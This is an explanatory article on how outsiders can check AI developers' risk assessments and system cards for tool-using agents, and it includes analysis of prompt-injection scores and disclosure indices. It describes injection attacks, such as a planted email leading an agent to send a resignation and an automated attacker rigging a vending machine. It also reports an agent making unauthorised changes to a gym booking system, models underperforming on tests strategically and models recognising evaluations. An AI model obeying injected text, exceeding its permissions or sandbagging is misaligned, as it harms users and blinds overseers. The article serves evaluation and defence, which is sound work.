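# How outsiders can check AI developers' risk assessments of tool-using assistants

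## Tool-using assistants and what it means to check a risk assessment

A tool-using assistant, also called an agent, is an AI system whose model can call tools, which are pieces of software that read from or act on the world outside the conversation. Examples include a browser, a mailbox connector, a command line and a payment function. Besides giving bad advice, as a chatbot without tools can, such an assistant can send emails, delete files or spend money. A risk assessment is the developer's account of what could go wrong with the system, how likely and how bad it is, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Most of what the public knows about these risks comes from the companies that sell the products. Checking a risk assessment means finding out, from outside the company, whether its statements are true and whether they support its conclusion.

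### The tool loop

The language model in a tool-using assistant requests operations, and ordinary software runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes this process as a loop. The programmer supplies a list of tools and the inputs each one takes, and the user makes a request. The model then produces either an answer or a structured call that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a mailbox search for "Lisbon". The software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model receives the whole conversation again and produces another call or a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange.

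Where a tool runs affects what an outsider can see. Most tools run on the programmer's own machines, where the programmer can record or block every call. Anthropic runs some tools itself, such as web search, and the programmer usually sees a record of the operation only after it has finished.

Because of the loop, an assistant's behaviour depends on the surrounding software and the tools as well as on the model. Different companies often supply these parts. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that most of them run their developers' own software on top of GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that no single company in the chain bears clear responsibility for the result.

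### Where harm can enter a single request

Suppose a user gives an assistant access to a mailbox, a browser and a stored payment card, and types "read my email and book the trip". The assistant searches for the dates, opens a few messages, looks up flights, fills in the passenger's details, pays, and emails the itinerary to a colleague. This takes perhaps a dozen turns of the loop, and harm can arise in most of them.

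In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content the assistant reads, such as a message, to make it act against its user's wishes. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that an attacker can do this without access to the assistant, by putting text where the assistant will later retrieve it, and demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant. The attack works because a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, and does not strictly separate commands from data as a database can. For that reason, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the problem may never have a complete fix. He advised designers to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever direct access to the tools would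 allow.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asks a browser agent for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email leads the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Broad requests make such attacks easier. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) warns users against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", and the trip request is nearly as broad.

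The booking can also go wrong without an attacker. The model may misread a date or send the itinerary to the wrong person. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that an early browser-using assistant, tested without safeguards, made 13 errors in 100 ordinary tasks, including sending an email to the wrong recipient. Harm can also come from the user, since someone who has broken into another person's mailbox can type the same request, and the loop will run in the same way.

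The model receives the travel tool's description and results but never its code, so it cannot observe what the tool does with a passport number. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, a notice from New Zealand's cyber security centre, lists components and integrations among the sources of risk in agents. The notice introduces the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries co-wrote.

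Finally, an assistant can pursue the user's goal in ways the user never authorised. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an ABC News report about an assistant that a user had asked to reserve gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

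### Product risk and severe risk

Product risk is harm in ordinary use, such as an assistant buying the wrong ticket or leaking an email. Severe risk is large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or an agent attacking outside systems. OpenAI tested Operator for the two separately. It counted mistakes on everyday tasks, and ran other tests to see whether Operator could help make biological weapons or acquire computing resources for itself. But the skills involved overlap. One of the biological tests had Operator navigate a DNA supplier's web shop, which takes much the same ability as buying a plane ticket.

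Wrong purchases and catastrophes require different kinds of evidence. Wrong purchases happen often enough to count, and the people who suffer them complain. Catastrophes have so far been rare, and nobody can wait for enough of them to estimate a rate, so an assessment of severe risk has to rest on tests of the assistant's abilities and on reasoning about what someone could do with them. A low rate of wrong purchases is almost no evidence that severe risk is low.

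### Five kinds of claim

Risk assessments mix five kinds of claim: what the system can do, how it tends to behave, how well its safeguards work, what the company does in practice, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These claims often appear in the same paragraph, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

A successful test shows that a system has a capability, but a failed test does not show that it lacks one, because a better prompt or tool might have produced a success. When OpenAI gave Operator more detailed prompts, its pass rate on one technical subtask went from 0 to 90 per cent. So a claim that a system *cannot* do something needs evidence of how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed. Testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse the task, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done it. *Frontier AI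 Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that as systems grow more capable, they become more likely to score low on tests strategically.

A system's tendencies are measured as rates. An assistant that can tamper with a waiting list might do so every time, or once in ten thousand bookings. Estimating the rate takes many runs on tasks like the ones users set, because it depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. OpenAI's 13 errors came from 100 prompts that its staff thought resembled future use, and a set with more email clean-up tasks might well have produced a different number. Records of real use would be better evidence, but the companies that run the product hold them.

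A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as refusal training, filters, monitors, permissions, or a request for the user's confirmation. How well it works depends on who is trying to get past it. OpenAI tested Operator against 31 prompt injection scenarios that older versions had been vulnerable to at some point, so a good score is evidence about known attacks but weak evidence about new ones, and real attackers adapt after each failure. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. The rate means little unless the reader knows how many tries the attackers had and what they knew. OpenAI trained an AI system to invent injections against its own browser agent and let that system use the agent's reasoning, which outside users do not get. An outsider's failure to break the same agent is therefore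 weaker evidence that the agent resists attacks than OpenAI's own failure would be.

Claims about practice are about what a developer's staff do, for example that they review every alert from a monitor, or that no model ships without the safety team's approval. The evidence for such claims comes from logs, minutes, approval emails and interviews with the employees who do the work, not from querying the model.

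The last claim, that the risk is acceptable, is a judgement that no test can measure. OpenAI concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", so an assistant that reads email is released with some of that risk remaining. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the other four claims, on the threshold someone chose, and on who bears the loss. The gym customer on the waiting list, for example, had not agreed to bear any risk. An outsider can accept every measurement in an assessment and still reject its conclusion. To check this claim, an outsider has to examine the reasoning, including whether the developer set the threshold before seeing the results.

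### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, from verification, which is confirming that a specific claim is true. Running the trip request five hundred times with test accounts and counting the wrong bookings is evaluation. If the developer has published an error rate of two per cent, verification is establishing that its staff ran the test on the version they named and got that figure. An outsider can therefore evaluate a product thoroughly without verifying anything the developer wrote about it.

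An audit may involve both. In their definition, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. They want audits of the most advanced developers to draw on non-public information, and they propose grading each audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

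*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more narrowly, to mean a check on a system's outcomes, mostly after release. It uses "assurance" for work that also covers how people built and ran the system, a distinction borrowed from accounting. So when readers hear that an assistant "passed an audit", they may not know whether anyone examined the company as well as the product.

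### Levels of access

What an outsider can check depends on what the developer lets them see. With black-box access, a tester can only query a system and observe its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under review. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this minimum is too little. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for any audit without being enough for a rigorous one. Access to a model's weights and internal activity (white-box access) permits stronger attacks and further training, and access to documentation, code and internal findings helps auditors aim their tests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also want auditors to state which access they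 had, since a test that finds no problems means different things at different levels of access.

| Access | What an outsider can do with it | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Read the developer's account and look for gaps and contradictions | All five as the developer states them, with little independent confirmation |
| The released product | Run tasks and attacks against the assistant as customers get it | Behaviour and safeguards, and a lower limit on capability |
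| The model with safeguards removed | Test ability with no refusals or filters in the way | Capability and, by comparison with the product, what the safeguards add |
| Internal systems and staff | Read logs and incident reports, interview employees, trace how staff ran the tests | Company practice, the accuracy of published results, the reasoning behind acceptability |

One argument for black-box testing is weaker for assistants that use tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats the results of such testing as guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for a model that only answers questions. But an assistant's behavior also depends on the contents of the mailbox and websites it visits, and responsible testers cannot freely use real mailboxes and websites. OpenAI told the outside testers of Operator to avoid tasks that could cause real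 harm. Some of them built mock websites and emails instead, and OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks.

### Why outsiders check, and why developers hold things back

Outsiders have reason to check a developer's risk assessment even if the developer is honest. Brundage and colleagues point to a conflict of interest, since the company that judges whether a system is safe enough also profits from releasing it, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. They add that close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts and that no company can foresee every way outsiders will use its product. In tests before release, government institutes in Britain and the United States have already found safety issues that developers then fixed.

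Outsiders could check risk assessments better if developers published more. The AI Agent Index found no published internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents as of December 2025, although some of their developers may have run tests and kept them private. But publishing everything would also do harm. A detailed description of how a monitor works helps people who want to evade it, and an account of how someone might use a model to build a weapon is itself dangerous. Logs contain users' private messages, and training methods are trade secrets.

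Brundage and colleagues favour the approach used in financial auditing, where independent experts examine confidential material under strict terms and publish their conclusions. In AI, such access has mostly depended on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors may publish.

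## Reading a system card for an assistant that acts

Outsiders usually begin with the system card, the document a developer publishes with a release to describe its tests, results and safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is a good worked example. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined a visual browser, a command line, a research tool and connectors to accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the card's figures are out of date, but the gaps in them recur in later cards.

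OpenAI sorted the product risks into three groups: prompt injection, the agent's own mistakes, and harmful requests from users. A separate part of the card covers severe risk. OpenAI treated the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe biological harm. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review by AI Lab Watch, pointed out that this was the first time OpenAI had called a system safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. The quality of the evidence about safeguards therefore mattered more than before.

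### Four scores for prompt injection

OpenAI reported four scores for resistance to prompt injection. Each is the share of test cases in which the agent did not follow the planted instructions. The card also has scores for two versions of Operator, the earlier browser-using assistant.

| What the planted instructions tried to do | ChatGPT agent | Operator o3 | Operator 4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distract the agent or steal data, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
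| Distract the agent, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Steal data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Steal data the agent would first have to fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

In the last test, a third of the attacks succeeded. For someone booking a trip, data already in the conversation might be a passport number they had typed in, and data the agent would have to fetch might be an old message in their mailbox. The older Operator o3 scored higher than the new agent on both kinds of theft. OpenAI acknowledged in the same card that a successful injection could do more damage in ChatGPT agent than in earlier products, because the agent had more tools at once.

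The agent scored 99.5% on artificially generated examples and 95% on scenarios that testers had found by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). The two tests also used different browsers, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent did better on the first because the attacks were weaker or because that test's text browser was safer. Either way, 99.5% is a poor summary of how well the agent resisted injection.

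OpenAI did not say how many cases each test contained. If each case counted once, as a pass or a fail, the smallest set that could produce scores of 67%, 75% and 58% has 12 cases, with 8, 9 and 7 passes. OpenAI may have used many more. But if it used 12, the new agent passed only one fewer case than Operator o3 in the last row, a difference too small to mean much.

The card also states that these scores measure only the model's behaviour, not the full set of defences around it. Those defences included automated monitors and filters, requests for the user's confirmation, limits on what the command line could fetch, and a "Watch Mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites when the user stopped paying attention. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not steal from it. Attacks probably succeeded less often against the product with these defences than against the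 model alone, but the card gives no figure for the difference.

Safeguards may add little protection. When Anthropic tested browser attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 model, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, so the older safeguards barely reduced the success rate. Anthropic also stated that its attacker adapted to failures and had 100 attempts per environment, and that each figure was based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The ChatGPT agent card gives none of this information about its own tests.

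Several cybersecurity organisations also attacked ChatGPT agent before release, looking for injections that could steal data. OpenAI did not name them or report what they found, how many attacks they tried or how many worked. It wrote only that their work had informed its tests and safeguards. Outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, examined the biological safeguards. After they found weaknesses and OpenAI fixed them, AI Lab Watch said it was unclear how hard the next weakness would be to find.

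### Confirmations and refusals

To limit mistakes, OpenAI trained the agent to ask the user before completing actions with outside effects, such as sending an email. In tests, it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, close to the rates for the two versions of Operator (92.1% and 90.8%). OpenAI said the true rate was higher because the test had wrongly marked many cases as failures, but it did not publish a corrected figure. The rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

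These scores measure only whether the agent asked for confirmation. An agent that has picked the wrong Friday can still ask whether to pay, and a user in a hurry may say yes. The card doesn't report how often users caught errors at this point, or how often the agent asked needlessly, which teaches people to approve requests without checking them. OpenAI also cited these tests in its discussion of prompt injection, but their description doesn't suggest that the test cases contained planted instructions. They are therefore weak evidence about whether the agent still asks when an attacker has told it not to.

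The third group of risks comes from the user. The agent refused 98.5% of test requests to invade someone's privacy and 97.0% of requests for banned financial activities such as gambling. For high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, it refused 89.0%, compared with 98% for Operator o3 and 92% for Operator 4o. A failure to refuse does not mean that money moved, since the agent might have got stuck or a bank might have blocked the transfer. Asking for confirmation is little help here, because the person approving the transfer is the one who requested it. The card omits the number of requests and whether the testers asked plainly or tried to disguise what they wanted.

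### Eight passes in eight tests

OpenAI's staff tested the agent by hand on eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally leaking private information. It passed all eight, but eight tests are too few to show that such leaks are rare.

Suppose the agent fails a fraction *p* of tasks like these. If the tasks are independent, it will pass all eight with probability (1 − *p*)^8. An agent that leaked data in one such task in ten would still pass all eight 43 per cent of the time, and one that leaked in one task in five would do so 17 per cent of the time. By convention, statisticians rule out only those failure rates that would have made so clean a result less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where (1 − *p*)^8 = 0.05, which gives

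*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

At 95 per cent confidence, eight passes without a failure are compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 31 per cent. The test therefore could not have distinguished a perfectly safe agent from one that leaked data in a quarter of such tasks. For *n* passes the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. OpenAI also reported 10 passes in 10 manual tests of whether the agent refused to make decisions about housing, jobs or credit from sensitive personal data, which gives a limit of 26 per cent. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, testers need 299 passes without a failure.

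The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and representative. Eight versions of the same web form would provide much less evidence than eight unrelated tasks. OpenAI's staff chose tasks they considered risky, which may have made the test harder than ordinary use, but they could not test for dangers they had not thought of. OpenAI also wrote that it "ensured" the data was not shared. If that means staff adjusted the agent until it passed, the formula does not apply.

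OpenAI similarly warned that the margins of error in its tests of severe risk could be too narrow for small test sets, especially when pass rates were near 0 or 100 per cent. It calculated these margins by repeatedly drawing new samples from the attempts it had already recorded. If every recorded attempt passed, every new sample contains only passes, so the margin of error is zero even if there were few attempts.

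### From fixed tests to trained attackers

The injection scores in the 2025 card came from collections of known or generated attacks. By December 2025, OpenAI had trained an AI attacker to write new injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which plays out how the agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection and tries again several times before producing a final version. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards success. It produced attacks that unfolded over tens or even hundreds of steps, including strategies that OpenAI had not seen in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

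OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist these attacks, sent it to all Atlas users, and used the records to improve its monitors and other defences. Its account is good evidence that the company looks for new attacks and responds to them. But the account contains no attack success rate from before or after the update, so it does not show how much safer the agent became. The update also means that the agent people use can change between system cards.

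In July 2026 OpenAI described another automated attacker, GPT-Red. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that GPT-Red trains alongside the models it attacks. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a failure, and the models earn one for resisting the attack and still finishing the user's task. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against an older model, GPT-5.1, in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on and that human red-teamers had also attempted. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. A system card that relied on the human testers would therefore make the same model look much safer than one that relied on GPT-Red.

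GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulated version. It got the machine to cut the price of one item to 50 cents, list an expensive item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### The cards of 2026

OpenAI first published its system card for the GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 and added results from GPT-Red on 3 August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against Sol, the largest of the three models. In a direct attack, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's rules. Indirect attacks, which place the instructions in emails, web pages or other content, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against the two smaller models. The indirect figure is the more relevant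 one for anyone who gives an assistant access to a mailbox, and for Sol it is about 75 times the direct one.

TechRepublic adds that these percentages are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. The number of breaches depends on how many attacks people launch and on what the assistant has permission to do. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that a success rate of about 3.8% still lets a sizable number of attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

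OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. Resistance on the indirect tests rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. The card also includes results from an outside benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. Attackers who had up to 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

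The success rate fell by a factor of about 18 on OpenAI's test and about 3 on Gray Swan's. Part of the gap may come from how the two tests count success. But OpenAI both trains and tests its models with GPT-Red's attacks, and the training may make them better at resisting GPT-Red than other attackers. For its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It describes no such precaution for the injection tests. The Gray Swan figure is probably the better guide to how Astra would fare against unfamiliar attackers.

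The Astra card assesses mistakes better than the 2025 card did. The earlier card mostly reported whether the agent asked for confirmation. For Astra, OpenAI measured whether something bad happened, using simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, but each could be done safely. OpenAI ran them with and without its confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask. Users get the policy by default.

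| Share of tasks with a bad outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

These results show how much the policy contributes, which no figure in the 2025 card did. Sol depended on it heavily, and Astra much less. Astra's data leaks were slightly more common with the policy than without it. That may be chance, but OpenAI gives no task counts, so a reader cannot check. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the 4.3% rate is not an estimate of how often real purchases go wrong.

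Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), 3.70% of attacks succeeded when the model used a browser without extra safeguards. With safeguards that screened what the model read and reviewed its risky actions, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes further than that result supports. If the scenarios are independent and representative, zero successes in 129 is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. That is a far tighter limit than eight tests can give, but an attacker who can send thousands of emails could succeed with a much lower rate.

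Opus 5.5 followed in September. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, though it helped most often with legitimate security work. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the results describe the model alone rather than the product.

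OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, shows that newer models are not safer in every respect. A commentary on it, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as reporting that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened in places, which led the company to adjust when the models refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI also found more signs that the new Astra recognised when it was being tested, and if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves otherwise.

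### Which figures can be compared

The safest comparisons are between models that one developer gave the same test at the same time, but even these need care. In the 2025 card, OpenAI graded one language test more strictly for ChatGPT agent but left the older model's scores unchanged, and disclosed that stricter grading would have lowered them by about three percentage points. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable with its new ones.

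Comparisons between developers are harder, even when both use a test with the same name. Anthropic and OpenAI each published Gray Swan results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 15 attempts per scenario. As The Space Lab reports, Anthropic's figure for Sol was 20.0%, from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and OpenAI's was 27.0%, from 1,810 attacks. Opus 5's 2.0%, from the first set of attacks, therefore should not be compared directly with Astra's 8.5%, from the second. A cautious reader might instead compare each model with Sol on the same set of attacks. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's, and Astra's was about a third. This suggests only weakly that Opus 5 is harder to hijack, because the attacks differed and the safeguards may have differed too.

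| Test | Attack success rates | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect attacks from GPT-Red | Sol 3.77%, Astra 0.21% | Between these two models |
| Gray Swan, as published by OpenAI | Sol 27.0%, Astra 8.5% | Between these two, though OpenAI specifies only that Astra had safeguards on |
| Gray Swan, as published by Anthropic | Sol 20.0%, Opus 4.8 5.5%, Opus 5 2.0% | Among the models in Anthropic's comparison |
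| Anthropic's browser attacks on Opus 5 | 3.70% without safeguards, none in 129 scenarios with them | Between the model and the protected product |

None of these can be compared with the 67% to 99.5% in the ChatGPT agent card, which came from different attacks on a different product. Results also vary with what the assistant is doing. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

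Developers also retire tests. NeuralTrust, a security company, reported that in June 2026 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's older injection test for connectors and 0.910 on the one for function calls. OpenAI dropped both from the Astra card in September, saying that recent models had saturated them, meaning that they scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. Dropping the connector test was reasonable, but dropping the function-call test is less clearly justified, and readers cannot judge that decision without Astra's score.

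A single outsider running the same attacks on every model would remove some of these problems. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that covers indirect prompt injection. The company also does private evaluations for AI developers, which gives it a reason not to offend them. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control of the findings and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest.

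### Questions to ask of any card

A reader who has a new card and half an hour can get a long way with these questions:

- Who wrote the attacks, and did the developer use the same attacker to train the model?
- How many different scenarios were there, and how many attempts did the attacker get at each? A thousand attempts at one scenario reveal little about the others.
- Did the developer test the bare model or the product with its safeguards, and if both, how far apart are the results?
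- What counts as a failure? An agent that obeys a planted instruction to change a font and one that sends away a tax return may each add one to the same total.
- Did the new model do worse than an older one on anything? Such results often sit in the middle of a table, while the summary reports the gains.
- Did outsiders test the system, and does the card contain what they found or only that they took part?
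- Has the card changed since release? OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publication, because it had set the test up wrongly, and recorded the correction in the card's change log.

Many cards leave several of these questions unanswered, and developers have reasons for that. OpenAI wrote that it left out the details of the attacks on ChatGPT agent, and of the changes it made in response, to avoid giving future attackers a roadmap. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red inside the company because a model that breaks most assistants would be valuable to criminals.

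These are good reasons to withhold the text of an attack or the rules a filter applies, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of test cases, the number of attempts, or the share of outside testers' attacks that succeeded. An attacker would probably gain little from learning whether a score of 67% came from 12 cases or 1,200. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic published attempt counts and results with and without safeguards, and did not reveal how any particular attack worked.

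## Comparing what different developers disclose

Each developer decides what goes into its system cards, so two cards rarely cover the same topics. Researchers who build a disclosure index address this by checking every developer's public documents against the same questions and recording the answers side by side.

### How researchers built the AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers disclose about 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates suggested by AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded requests across many kinds of task. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming skills. The agent or its developer had to be prominent, for example through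 10,000 online searches or a valuation of $1 billion. These rules exclude most small developers, specialised agents, and systems that companies use only internally. Of the 30 agents, 12 were chat assistants, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 automated business tasks.

The researchers then defined 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. Eight fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, isolation from other systems, the risks the developer evaluated, the results of those evaluations, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents.

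Seven authors filled in the fields from public documents, without running any tests. Each filled in particular fields for all 30 agents, which helps keep a field's meaning constant across developers. A second person reviewed every entry. The authors wrote "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that something did not exist.

The companies received their draft entries by email on 12 December 2025 and had until 11 January to send corrections, a period that included the Christmas holidays. Only 23% responded, and only four of 30 offered substantive comments. Most entries are therefore outsiders' interpretations that the companies have not confirmed.

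### What the counts say

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). They counted 227 blanks across all 1,350 fields. If they counted blanks the same way both times, about 8% of the non-safety fields were blank. Business agents had the highest share of blank safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat assistants (44%).

According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents have frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count depends on interpretation. The site's home page lists 30 agents, including three Gemini products, but none is called Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The entry for Claude Code refers to a section of the system card for Opus 4.5, a model that other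 products also use. Elsewhere in their paper, Staufer and colleagues count only two agents with dedicated system cards.

The number of agents that have had outside testing is also unclear, ranging from three to seven depending on what counts as testing. The researchers documented testing for three agents (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) and found no information for 23, which leaves four unexplained. ChatGPT agent and Claude Code may be two of these, since both entries mention outside tests. HubSpot's Breeze may be another, because a security firm tried to break into it, although HubSpot published no methods or results.

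Eight agents had known incidents or reported security concerns. Two of the five browser agents had documented prompt injection vulnerabilities.

### One entry, from source to field

Coding developers' disclosures into the Index's fields removes a lot of detail. For example, the Index's entry on ChatGPT agent draws mainly on OpenAI's July 2025 system card, but several fields contain much less than the card does.

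| Topic | In OpenAI's system card | In the Index entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection results | Four scores, from 67% to 99.5% | "internal datasets" |
| Outside testing | Unnamed cybersecurity organisations looked for injections, and several groups tested biological risks or safeguards | SecureBio's biological tests |
| Memory | Switched off to prevent data theft | Off at launch in one field, able to use stored memories in another |

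The entry does not mention that outsiders looked for injections, or that a third of the attacks succeeded in one of the injection tests. It also lists models up to GPT-5.1 as available, although OpenAI wrote the card before it released GPT-5. The safety fields and the model field may therefore describe different systems.

The coders found no known incidents for ChatGPT agent, but they found some for ChatGPT, the product that contains it. An incident can be missing from an agent's record because a coder filed it under the parent product.

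### Comparing with the 2024 edition

The first edition of the AI Agent Index covered 67 systems, but it differs too much from the 2025 edition to show a reliable trend. Its selection rules were broader, it included agents from academic groups, and only nine of its fields are unchanged in the 2025 edition. Any change in the share of agents with published safety tests could therefore be due to the change in the sample. The comparison supports only the broad finding that developers published little about safety in either year. The change in the sample also explains the lower response rate in 2025, since Staufer and colleagues report that the academic groups had been much readier to reply.

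### Rating safety frameworks

Another approach is to rate what companies promise. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, developers pledged to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve of these frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. They scored each framework from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that wrote "we may consider" a measure scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

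The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, with 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four groups respectively. OpenAI came next with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best provision among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is in provisions that some competitor has already put in writing.

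Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI beat Anthropic on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic did better in the other two groups. If identification and analysis counted for 30% each and the other groups for 20% each, OpenAI would lead by about half a point. The choice of documents also affects the scores. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considered other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third, but that score still warrants some caution.

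The ratings cover what companies wrote, not what they did or whether their plans would work. They also concern severe risk, so a company could score 100% while selling an assistant that regularly makes everyday mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight.

### Checking voluntary commitments

The Seoul pledge was easy to check because it required signatories to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues list six that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Yet Staufer and colleagues credit Zhipu, now called Z.ai, with a safety framework, probably because they count any company-wide safety documentation as one. Two indices can therefore give the same company opposite marks without either being wrong.

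It is harder to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe one clear failure, in which xAI released Grok 4 without a system card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. xAI had also included specific capability thresholds in a draft of the framework but removed them from the final version. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds.

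A count of broken promises would miss that change, since a company cannot break a promise it has withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anyone who tracks commitments therefore needs to keep old versions of them.

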